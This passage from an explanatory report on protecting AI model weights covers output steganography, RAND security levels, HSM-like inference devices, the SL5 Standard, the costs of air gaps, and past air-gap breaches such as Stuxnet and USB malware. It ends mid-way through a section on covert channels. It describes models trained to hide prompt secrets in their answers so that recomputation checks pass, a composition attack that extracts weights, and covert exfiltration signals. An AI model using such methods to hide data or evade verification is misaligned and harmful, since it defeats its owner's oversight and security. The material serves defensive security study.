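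Data can also leave in ways that don't affect the tokens, such as the timing of replies. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't use these, and recommend sending replies at a steady pace. Their method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the weights. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes models trained to take secrets from their prompts and hide them in their answers. Recomputing such an answer with the same weights would reproduce the hidden message, so the answer would pass the check.

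Both studies of weight theft tested only text chat. Rinberg and colleagues thank a colleague for insights "drawn from implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings", but don't describe the results. Real services also use shortcuts that the experiments left out, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any drafted token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more acceptable tokens to choose from.

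In principle, an owner could verify images and audio in the same way, by fixing the seed and recomputing the file. But these files are large and people can't see or hear small changes in them, so even a tiny tolerance for rounding differences could leave room for a lot of hidden data, though neither paper measures how much. Keeping the language model on separate machines from those that produce speech and pictures, as Brown and colleagues suggested, would also help, because the owner could verify the text before it reaches the other machines.

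Verification is harder for agents, which use a model to operate other software. The verification server can recompute the tokens in an agent's search queries and commands, but it needs an exact record of everything the agent had read by then, including web pages that may since have changed. Agents' prompts also become very long. Rinberg and colleagues found that their method got slightly worse as prompts grew to 12,000 tokens, and agents often work with many more.

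The rule that every outgoing message must match a customer's request would also need to change, since an agent may contact dozens of websites to complete one task. The software around the model, rather than the model, may decide when to send each web request and what technical details to include. Recomputing the model's tokens can't verify the timing or those details, so the owner would have to restrict them separately, for instance by sending every web request through a gateway that rewrites it in a fixed format.

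## What it takes to run AI behind an air gap

With an air gap, a person has to carry every answer out, which makes it much harder to hide data in a model's answers. But the gap also cuts the model off from customers, the web and most of the people who work on it. How much this isolation hinders the owner depends on whether they want to train the model, study it, use it inside the company or sell access to it.

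### What each kind of work needs from outside

Training suits an air gap fairly well because the owner can bring in most of what it needs beforehand, mainly the training data. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's data came to more than 10 TB, which would fit on a few drives. Training is harder for models that keep learning from data as it arrives, for instance to spot financial fraud, because an isolated site could only get that data late and in batches.

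An air gap makes repairs harder. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, reports that hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. At an isolated site, people have to carry in every replacement part, and the manufacturer can't diagnose faults over the Internet. A broken drive may still hold model weights, so the owner would probably have to destroy it rather than return it under warranty.

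Because of these failures, training software regularly saves the model's current state in a checkpoint, from which training can resume. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A long training run can therefore leave many copies of the weights, and all of them have to stay behind the air gap.

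An engineer studying a model typically writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries something else. RAND's SL3 allows this in an isolated room, where engineers can run any code on the weights and see unlimited output. The computers must have no working connections, and nobody may take electronic devices in or out. The room's security relies on people being unable to remember or write down more than a tiny part of a model. RAND found the approach promising but costly and hard to scale, and would limit it to 50 people.

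Staffing such a room may be the greatest difficulty. Lisa Thiergart, the speaker in *Security*, co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists preparing for RAND's highest security level. She said that engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She also thought that US security clearances took too long for the industry, that companies couldn't replace their many engineers who weren't US citizens, and that strict limits on sharing information would reduce productivity too much. These were informal impressions from her dealings with the companies.

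A model that only staff use can answer questions inside the isolated network, but it can't look anything up on the web. The owner can copy in websites and code libraries, but the copies go out of date and need replacing. Lack of web access matters less for automated AI research, in which models design and run experiments with little human help, because most of the work is computation on material already inside the network. Thiergart and colleagues treat such research as a primary use for SL5. They expect more of the best models' value to come from this research and less from customers.

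Isolation may become cheaper for AI companies over time. For now, a company that isolates its best model would have to give up the income from selling access to it or keep a second copy outside the air gap, where a thief could steal it.

A public service can't run behind an air gap, because customers' requests arrive automatically. RAND therefore exempts production use from complete isolation and proposes that such services use a device that runs the model but can't release it. One of the open research problems Thiergart listed is whether companies could continue to serve models at SL5.

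### RAND's two designs for SL5

At SL5, RAND wants every copy of the weights to be either in a completely isolated network or in one of these devices.

The isolated network would host training and any research that needs direct access to the weights. Besides the reviews and size limits described earlier, RAND wants staff to encrypt outgoing data and store it on media that are easy to destroy, such as optical discs. The rules apply even in an emergency. If a critical system breaks down, staff may not plug in an outside device to find the fault, so the system may stay down longer.

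RAND makes an important exception by allowing the weights to leave the isolated network inside a device modelled on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret without releasing it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important signing keys in such modules. The module signs documents with the key, but nobody can read the key, including the staff who run the module.

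An HSM for AI would take in a prompt and send out an answer. RAND's requirements are strict:

- The weights, and not just the keys that decrypt them, exist only inside the device.
- The device can run the model and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, but do nothing else.
- The hardware enforces these limits, so that an attacker can't remove them by tampering with software.
- A tamper-proof enclosure protects the device against advanced physical attacks.
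- The device sits in a protected environment that meets the SL4 rules, including the limit on outgoing data.

RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches because no person or group can do anything with the weights beyond a few fixed operations. It would also let a company serve customers over a network, but the SL4 limit would restrict how many, since it allows the one-terabyte model only about 400 tokens a second.

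It is difficult to build a device that protects a model's weights the way existing hardware protects an encryption key. A typical key has 256 bits, and a one-terabyte model is about 31 billion times as large. Running the model usually takes several AI chips, so the device has to protect all of them and the links between them. The chips also have to work on decrypted weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, explains that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for models this large.

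Fine-tuning can also expose the weights. It relies on a loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's output is from the desired one. If users could choose any formula, they could use its scores to extract the weights one by one. RAND would therefore restrict the formulas and settings so tightly that all the requests in a device's normal lifetime could not reveal enough to reconstruct the weights.

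An attacker can steal weights by combining operations that are each legitimate. A model works largely by multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. If an attacker can feed in a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the result is one row of the table. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and found no protection against it in current commercial products. They suggest having the chip check that operations run in an approved order, or merging many small operations into larger ones that don't expose intermediate results.

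For the enclosure, RAND refers to "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic devices. That standard has only four levels, so this is probably a mistake. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for guidance.

### What has changed since 2024

When RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, nobody had developed the HSM-like devices, and without them a company couldn't serve customers at that level. Other measures went far beyond normal practice, such as mathematically verifying key hardware and using only software the company had written itself or got from an extremely reliable source. RAND expected companies would probably need help from the national security community to put all these measures in place.

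Two years later, RAND concluded that organisations could build one kind of SL5 facility, the secure inference data centre described earlier, with proven technology. Engineers would design the whole facility together, from the general concept down to the circuits, and leave out every unnecessary feature. A simpler system has fewer places for flaws, and engineers can mathematically prove that its most critical parts behave as intended. The design protects customers' data and the company's algorithms as well as the weights.

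RAND names three constraints: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software is a serious constraint for AI companies because they often change how they run their models to make them faster or cheaper. The design also doesn't cover training, so someone has to bring in a trained model from another equally secure site.

The two judgements are compatible because they concern different operations. In 2024, RAND considered a company that trains, studies and sells its models at SL5. In 2026, it described a facility that only runs finished models, for users who can accept a restricted service. The 2026 study also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the facility is still unproven even if the technology is proven.

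Progress on the chips has been slower. In 2024, AI chips had only early versions of trusted execution environments, which didn't protect against physical attacks. As of March 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial products still excluded physical attacks from their protections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, so an attacker who compromised that processor might get past the protection. New security features have to be in a chip's design before manufacturing starts and can take years to develop.

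Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology, the organisation behind the SL5 Task Force, warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. RAND's lead author, Nevo, also calls for a faster effort and proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

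### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public plan for an isolated AI company is the SL5 Standard. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, and the SL5 Task Force's web copy (2026), updated on 4 June, is also version 0.1. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* gives a reason to start with these: building security into a data centre from the beginning is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes there is no other way. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

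The plan's outer layer is the SL5 Network, which connects offices and data centres to each other but not to the outside world. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves within that network, the only places where anyone may read or run the weights. The draft adds its own requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The table summarises those requirements that cover networks and communications, with NIST's codes.

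| Control | What the SL5 Standard requires |
|---|---|
| SC-7, network boundary | No connection to any external network. Sites may connect to each other through encrypted channels. |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave each weight enclave, with monitoring for hidden data and unusual traffic |
| SC-7(21), isolating components | Each enclave in a single facility, with no direct network connection to another enclave. Transfers above the cap go on encrypted physical media. |
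| SC-8(1) and SC-29, encryption in transit | Encryption of all traffic between AI chips in an enclave. Between sites, at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. |
| SC-8(5), protected cables | Hardened, alarmed cable routes for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if it is encrypted |
| SC-13, type of encryptor | Devices validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. Stronger types certified by the US National Security Agency (NSA) may be preferable if the government makes them available. |
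| SC-15(3), devices in secure areas | No wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video conferencing |
| SC-28(3), encryption keys | Key storage on each AI chip that the server cannot read |
| SC-32 and SC-49, separation | Enclaves physically and logically separate from the rest of the network. AI chips that can deny the server access to their memory. |

The draft calls the weight enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but people and programs in the outer network can send them requests and get answers automatically, so by Shirey's definition the enclaves are not air-gapped from that network. Each enclave is closer to a cluster behind a gateway with an egress limit, inside a larger network that has no outside connections. A thief has to get the weights out of the enclave and then out of the larger network.

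In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the cap on each enclave to the owner and list it among their open questions. Like any egress limit, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. That may not hold for automated research, where a company may want thousands of copies of a model working at once.

The draft suggests several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave can delete a model's intermediate reasoning and send only the conclusion. If nine-tenths of the model's output is intermediate reasoning, this lets the enclave send ten times as many answers in the same amount of data. It can also combine many results into a summary. Or the strongest model could write only the plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside the enclave carry it out.

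Researchers would notice the rules on code most. They are not allowed to program interactively inside an enclave, and every program has to pass tests and get a cryptographic signature before it runs there. RAND's isolated room allows quick trial and error, but here researchers can do that only in the outer network, where they have no direct access to the weights. This is a serious limitation for people who study how a model works internally, because they need that access.

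Everything a model might read also has to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened it for hostile content. A person then reviews at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a company would have to accept the delay without getting reliable protection.

Routine maintenance takes more people. The secure areas follow US government rules for rooms that hold top-level secrets, and two fully vetted people must be present at all times. A technician from the chip manufacturer needs an escort throughout the visit. Hardware at a large site fails every day, so the site would need many escorts or its own repair staff.

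### Encrypted links between sites

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes an outer network for engineers who won't move to the desert. They can work in a secure office, for example in San Francisco, and reach a distant data centre over an encrypted link. One of the draft's three main open questions is whether a company can protect such a link against a state.

A network encryptor at the edge of a site encrypts everything that leaves and decrypts everything that arrives. With two in series, the second encrypts the output of the first, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. If a state has a 10% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, and the two flaws are independent, it has a 1% chance of knowing both.

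Using different suppliers makes the two devices less likely to share a flaw, but only if the flaw is a mistake in a particular product. The draft doesn't require the devices to use different encryption algorithms. If both depend on the same mathematics and a state can break it, the second device adds little protection.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical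 systems earlier.

The statement doesn't name the algorithms, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods. So outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect a given encryptor or how much computing power an attack would take.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but an SL5 facility has to withstand the few attackers most likely to find such weaknesses themselves, and the companies point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. The Rupture Brief reports that in the US government's notices of 2 December, three agencies jointly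 saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

States have been ahead of public cryptography before. RAND gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. It became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the NSA already knew about it then.

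This doesn't prove that long-distance links are unsafe, but owners should protect them with post-quantum encryption and avoid relying on the same kind of mathematics in both devices. They should also assume that an attacker is recording the traffic and may be able to read it years later, which is a good reason to keep the weights off the links altogether.

The draft already requires any transfer between enclaves that is too large for the cap to travel on encrypted media. A couriered drive and a long cable both rely on encryption, but a thief first has to get hold of the drive, while an eavesdropper can tap the cable anywhere along its route without anyone noticing.

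An air gap makes it very difficult to train a model across several sites. During training, the sites have to exchange gradients, which are numbers that show how to change each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of gradients at 16 bits each is 2 TB. A courier can easily carry that, but with one trip a day and one exchange per update, a run of 100,000 updates would take 274 years.

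The sites would have to work independently for long periods and combine their results occasionally. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by courier for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, but they call the idea speculative. Couriers would also have to carry 2 TB out of each site every day, or 60 TB a month, which is 1,200 times what RAND would allow to leave an isolated network.

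The industry is moving away from isolation, with companies spreading training over several linked sites because a single site can't get enough power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can train a model together almost in real time. They warn that such connections let attackers intercept traffic or insert themselves between the sites. If long-distance links prove unsafe, a company at SL5 may have to fit each training run into one facility, where the local power supply would limit the size of the model.

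Without trustworthy links, the San Francisco office would lose its connection to the data centre, and the company would have to build near its engineers or persuade them to move. Even with such links, it isn't clear how the draft's rule on protected cables would work for an office hundreds of kilometres away, since guarding a cable that long would be extremely expensive.

### What official standards say about isolation

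Owners will find little help with any of this in official standards. According to NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published in July 2026, no established standards or guidelines specifically cover AI data centre security. The draft mentions air gaps only in passing, as a measure "sometimes" needed to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, not as a defence against the theft of weights.

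The draft describes a connected data centre, with a gateway for customers' requests and special computers that move large amounts of data in and out at high speed. It notes that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of data through these gateways, but suggests no figures. It leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to a related project, though these matter most once the network connection is gone. The draft was open for public comment until 25 September, so the final version may say more.

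FAI compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train leading models. It concluded that the standards work well for their intended systems but were not written for AI training. They were mostly designed on the assumption that the important traffic crosses the boundary between a data centre and the outside world, where the owner can inspect it. In AI training, most traffic flows between chips inside the building, at speeds that make inspection impractical and through equipment that often has no point at which to do it.

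An air gap protects a site's outer boundary, but an intruder who gets inside may be able to move between machines unnoticed. FAI recommends isolating the management network, which administrators use to restart machines and update their built-in software, because an attacker who controls it could take over a whole cluster. FAI mainly proposes adding AI-specific requirements to existing standards, as Thiergart and colleagues have done with NIST's catalogue.

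### Isolated systems in use

Governments have run AI models on isolated networks for some time. In May 2024, Microsoft said that it had installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no Internet connection. This shows that a finished model can be useful behind an air gap, at least to people who already work there. It is little evidence of whether the system could withstand an attack that another state made a top priority. If the developer also serves the model to the public, thieves can target copies outside the isolated network.

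Public evidence suggests that AI companies are planning air-gapped systems rather than running them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic mentioned air-gapped networks as a possibility. The Institute for Security and Technology says that current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5. A company that had gone further might not announce it, since RAND advises owners to keep the details of how they protect their weights secret.

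## How attackers get into an air-gapped network

An air-gapped AI site still has to move data, equipment and people in and out. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that the site needs security updates and training data, and that its owner will eventually want to take out the trained models. He said most organisations with air-gapped networks use USB sticks for these transfers. The site also needs replacement chips and drives and technicians to fit them, and its staff come and go every day.

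According to RAND, an isolated computer is harder to attack only because it is harder to reach. Once attackers reach it, they can use the same methods as on a connected computer. They can trick a user into opening a malicious file, or exploit a software flaw that lets their code run without any action by a user.

### Removable media

Malware can cross an air gap on a USB stick without the person carrying the stick knowing. In the pattern Nevo described, the malware infects a connected computer, such as an engineer's, and copies itself onto the next stick the engineer plugs in. When the engineer uses that stick on the isolated network, the malware copies itself again. It can then send data from that network out on a later stick.

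When somebody plugs in a USB stick, the computer automatically does several things, such as prompting the user to choose what to do with it. None of these steps is supposed to run a program from the stick, but a flaw in any of them can let malware run.

Some attackers leave infected USB sticks where employees will find them, such as the car park. People often plug in a stick they find to see whose it is. According to Nevo, this has happened at several US nuclear sites.

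### Stuxnet

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm (malware that spreads by copying itself between computers). It targeted the plant at Natanz in Iran, which enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges, and caused centrifuges there to destroy themselves. Press accounts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it.

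Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run machinery such as centrifuges, and engineers often program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier*, a technical analysis from February 2011, describes how the Stuxnet worm searched for those Windows computers. The worm spread through local networks and on removable drives, and exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. When it found a computer with the right Siemens software, it changed the code on the controller and hid the change from the engineers.

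The attackers couldn't rely on sending commands to the worm once it was inside the network, so they built in everything it needed for the sabotage. Copies on the same local network could also update one another, so a newer version only had to reach one of the computers.

The attackers behind Stuxnet infected other organisations before their target. Every copy of Stuxnet logged the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and used the logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers struck these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010, one of them three times and another twice. At one, somebody plugged the same infected USB stick into three computers on the same day.

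Another security company, Kaspersky, later named the five. Help Net Security's *First victims of the Stuxnet worm revealed* reports that they all worked with industrial control systems, and Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that they had close links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran* (2011) gives the likely reason for choosing them. A classified plant probably has no direct Internet connection, so an attacker might infect companies that are likely to share information with the plant and pass on the malware along with the information.

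The logs also showed that all the infections had started outside the Natanz plant, so the early story that Stuxnet had escaped from it was wrong. The worm then spread much further than its makers probably wanted, which Virus Bulletin attributes to errors and design flaws. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

How the worm got into the plant itself is less certain. Symantec suggested that a contractor or an insider had brought it in, perhaps on a removable drive, but labelled its whole scenario as speculation. RAND cites a more detailed account, published by Yahoo News in 2019, in which the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into Natanz, and he plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. The two accounts are compatible, since the attackers made at least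 three versions of the worm and may have used more than one route. But the story of the mechanic relies on press reporting rather than on technical evidence like the logs.

The link between the worm and the damage is partly an inference too. International inspectors who visited Natanz in late 2009 found that the plant had taken almost 1,000 centrifuges offline, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The timing fits the first known infections, in June 2009, but the count doesn't show why the centrifuges had stopped.

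### Other malware on USB sticks

In 2008, malware called agent.btz infected the US Department of Defense. According to RAND, it came from a USB device found in a car park on a military base in the Middle East, and the incident led to the creation of US Cyber Command. Some researchers attribute agent.btz to the hacking group Turla, but others aren't convinced.

That dispute appears in a study by the security company ESET (2021), which compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together, often with one part on a connected computer and another on the isolated network. The 17 cover about 15 years, and ESET found that they had a lot in common:

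- All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no real attack that used a more exotic channel, such as sound or radio waves.
- All of them spied on their targets, and all were built for Windows. Stuxnet counts as spying because it also collected information about engineering projects on the computers it infected, as SecurityWeek explains.
- More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, either to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from there.
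- About half could only send data out. The others could also receive commands, but most understood only a few, such as an instruction to steal files whose names matched a pattern.

Most of the frameworks let the attacker work remotely, through an infected computer with an Internet connection. A few involved no connected computer, and ESET concluded that in those cases the attackers must have had somebody on site to prepare the USB drive, run the malware and collect the stolen data.

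Several frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them. For example, SecurityWeek reports that USBStealer dates back to at least 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. Such delays occur partly because security companies discover much new malware through automatic reports from their customers' computers, which isolated computers can't send.

The study can only describe malware that somebody has found or leaked. ESET knew of three of the 17 frameworks only from the leaked Vault 7 files about the CIA's hacking tools, so there are probably others that have not been found or leaked. The study also counted only malware that communicates across the gap, which excludes an employee who copies files by hand. Its findings are therefore stronger evidence that USB drives work than that attackers use only USB drives.

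USB attacks continued after the study. In 2024, ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had used USB drives to steal sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. It is unclear who the group works for.

Owners can block much of this route by controlling removable media. At SL3, RAND recommends disabling USB ports for any device the owner hasn't approved. At SL4, it recommends removing the ports or filling them with epoxy, and switching off every feature that runs programs automatically. Updating Windows also helps, because Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in the decade before ESET's study. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas pointed out that an air gap doesn't prevent attackers from exploiting outdated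 systems or poor employee habits.

Data still has to enter an air-gapped network, so the owner has to keep at least one approved way to bring it in. Attackers can hide malware in an approved delivery. Scanning the delivery will catch malware that resembles known examples, but it may miss an attack that uses a zero-day.

### Suppliers and components

An attacker can also tamper with a product before it reaches the isolated site or, in an extreme case, own the supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. According to RAND, this gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. A customer who checked a new machine for signs of tampering during delivery would probably have found none, because the manufacturer itself was working for the two agencies.

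AI sites have an unusually large amount of code to check. Nevo said that firmware, the software built into AI chips, usually gets no independent audit, and that the programs used to train models depend on a sprawling collection of third-party code. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the strict review it recommends at SL4. The owner would have to put great effort into securing them or write replacements.

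Besides its SL5 limits on software sources, RAND would accept hardware only from suppliers continuously vetted by well-informed organisations, such as national security agencies. An attacker could still compromise one of the few trusted suppliers. The Stuxnet attackers misused this kind of trust by obtaining signing certificates that belonged to two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The certificates let them give some of Stuxnet's components valid digital signatures, which are meant to prove who made a piece of software.

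Small accessories can be as dangerous as servers. Nevo pointed out that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that hides a small computer and a radio transmitter. Plugging it in would give the attacker a wireless connection to the isolated machine. Nevo hadn't seen reports of anyone using this particular product in an attack, but US National Security Agency documents leaked by Edward Snowden mention USB equipment with hidden transmitters for communicating with malicious software on air-gapped computers.

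RAND recommends that SL5 sites look for such devices by inspecting all equipment frequently, for instance every week, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. Inspectors could still miss a malicious circuit inside a chip, because the chip may look exactly like a genuine one.

### Recruited and deceived staff

An attacker who can't get malware into a delivery may be able to persuade someone who works at the site to carry it in. Nevo said that intelligence agencies find out what an employee already believes and invent a story to match. For example, an employee who thinks the company should be more open may get a request from a supposed journalist, and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast may hear from people who claim to want to slow it down. AI companies may instead expect a recruiter to offer an employee millions to betray their values, and trust their staff to refuse.

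The recruiter doesn't have to reveal which country is behind the request, which lowers the risk if the employee reports the approach. Recruiters may also start with a small favour that seems harmless and later threaten to expose it. Some recruits need no deception. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, openly disagreed with US policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her, and she passed it secrets from 1985 to 2001.

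RAND's main recommended defence is to stop anyone acting alone. At SL4, no individual or pair can physically get to the weights without further approval. At SL5, even authorised staff can't interact with the system unless other trusted people are present. This makes it much harder for a single recruited insider to plug in a drive or change a setting. It works less well if the attacker has recruited two people, or if the second person doesn't understand what the first is doing. It also does little against malware that nobody knows about, because two honest employees can still carry in an infected USB stick.

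Companies can also screen their staff. At SL3, RAND recommends extensive checks every six months for anyone with access to the weights, and encourages employees to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking sensitive data, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. Even if everyone who noticed had reported it, more than 60% of the cases would still have happened.

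### Physical entry

Attackers can also enter the site themselves, often by posing as someone with an ordinary reason to be there. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, thieves posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded what employees typed, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND notes that attackers can use any service with access to the right room, even one unrelated to computers. A foreign agency can also reduce its risk by anonymously hiring local criminals to break in.

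Encrypting the drives isn't enough to stop an intruder who gets to a machine. The intruder can install something that records the password the next time an employee enters it, but at an isolated site, the intruder may have to return to collect the password or recruit someone who can.

RAND's SL3 includes frequent searches for intruders, such as hourly, and regular searches for unauthorised devices, such as monthly. SL5 adds several armed guards at all times. Electronic cameras and locks can have the same weaknesses as other computers. RAND describes how activists got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras, and points out that an attacker could use such access to find blind spots or switch the cameras off during a break-in. Guards therefore need to be able to protect the site even when the cameras and locks fail.

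### Accidental connections

Mistakes create some of the ways into an isolated network. Many of the networks that hold US government secrets are regularly tested to see whether they can communicate with the Internet. One expert told RAND that "unintended communication events" occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

The number comes from a single interviewee, and RAND doesn't say whether it applies to each network or to all of them together. It would mean an accident almost every day if it described one network, but fairly rare accidents if it covered all the classified networks of a large government. Either way, it is evidence that isolation can fail even where people take it very seriously, but an AI company can't use it to estimate how often to expect a failure.

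Commercial networks may be less isolated than their owners think. *Air-Gapped*, an infographic from the security training organisation SANS that accompanies a sponsored paper by Nguyen (2026), warns that many organisations have only "assumed isolation" because cloud services and live data sharing have created hidden connections.

An accidental connection is useful only to an attacker who is ready for it. Malware already inside the network could keep checking for a way out and use the connection when one appears. An attacker can also try to cause such a connection. RAND describes attackers disrupting an important service, hoping that staff will connect outside equipment to find the fault. SL5 bans connecting outside equipment even in an emergency, which prevents this attack if staff obey the ban while the system is down and managers are waiting.

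RAND's automated isolation tests can reveal a mistake quickly, but they only find connections that the test software can reach from where it runs, using the methods it tries. They also won't detect a connection to another internal network that has no Internet access, or a USB stick carried between the two networks.

### RAND's scores for air-gapped networks

The table compares RAND's scores for crossing an air gap digitally with its scores for four other ways in. As before, 1 means up to a 20% chance of success and 5 means more than 80%.

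| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Leaving infected devices for staff to find | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A standard state operation (OC4) has more than an 80% chance of success with phishing against a connected company, but only a 20–40% chance of getting into an air-gapped network digitally. This supports Nevo's view that an air gap makes attacks much harder but not impossible. A top-priority state operation (OC5) still has a 60–80% chance of getting into an air-gapped network digitally.

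The first row is for a target with an air gap but otherwise only basic security. The other rows are for targets that may not have one, so the scores for bribery or tampered equipment may be too high for an isolated site with strict rules. The experts disagreed widely about air gaps, suppliers, physical entry and recruitment, so small differences between these scores mean little.

### From centrifuges and documents to weights

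None of these cases involved model weights. Stuxnet is strong evidence that a determined state can get malware into an isolated site, but sabotage doesn't require bringing anything back out. Stuxnet's makers also had to know exactly how the plant had set up its controllers, and Symantec thought they would have needed a copy of the equipment for testing, five to ten core developers and about six months. Malware could probably find a file of model weights with less preparation, because the file is easy to recognise by its size.

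Reading the file may be harder. If the owner has encrypted the weights or locked them inside a device, the malware needs a way around that protection. About half of the frameworks ESET studied couldn't receive commands, so their makers had to plan every step beforehand. An attacker using one of these frameworks couldn't respond to an unexpected obstacle without sending in new malware.

The espionage cases are closer to weight theft because the attackers got data out. But documents take up far less space than weights, and in that respect the cases more closely resemble the theft of training techniques.

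The known malware also wouldn't work unchanged on most AI clusters, which run Linux rather than Windows. That would be a minor obstacle for a state that can write new malware, and the staff who prepare files for the isolated network may well use Windows.

The biggest difference may be in the defences. The victims in these cases used USB drives, and it isn't publicly known how carefully most of them checked what came in. The cases show that attackers can get past an air gap when people routinely carry drives across it. But no public case describes an attack on a site that had removed its USB ports, vetted its suppliers and required a second person to be present for all work, so the cases don't show how often an attacker would succeed there.

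## Getting the weights out across an air gap

One infected USB stick may be enough to get malware into an isolated network, and the malware can be smaller than a megabyte. A one-terabyte model is at least a million times larger than that. To steal it, the attacker has to get all that data past the people and equipment guarding the exits, either by transmitting it as a signal or by having someone carry it out.

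### Signals from isolated computers

A running computer gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and the current it draws from the mains varies with its workload. Malware can vary one of these to encode data, which a nearby receiver can record. This is a covert channel, a way of sending data through something not designed for communication.

Each medium has its own limits. Wires inside a computer emit radio waves when the current in them changes, but they make poor antennas, so the signal doesn't travel far. Status lights can blink thousands of times a second, but the receiver needs a line of sight to them. A phone's microphone can pick up changes in the noise of fans and power supplies, but only from a few metres away. Heat is the slowest medium because a computer takes a long time to warm up and cool down. Changes in current travel along a building's wiring, so the attacker needs a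 sensor there.

Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University has done much of this research. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) reviews his experiments and those of others, and provides most of the figures in the next table. The figure for memory chips comes from Guri's *RAMBO* (2024). The laser figure comes from *LaserShark* (2021), for which Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues aimed a beam at a device's built-in status light and recorded the response. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes sending data by switching USB devices on and off, and also compiles the rates for magnetic fields and power wiring.

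| Signal | Highest rate reported | Position of the receiver | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
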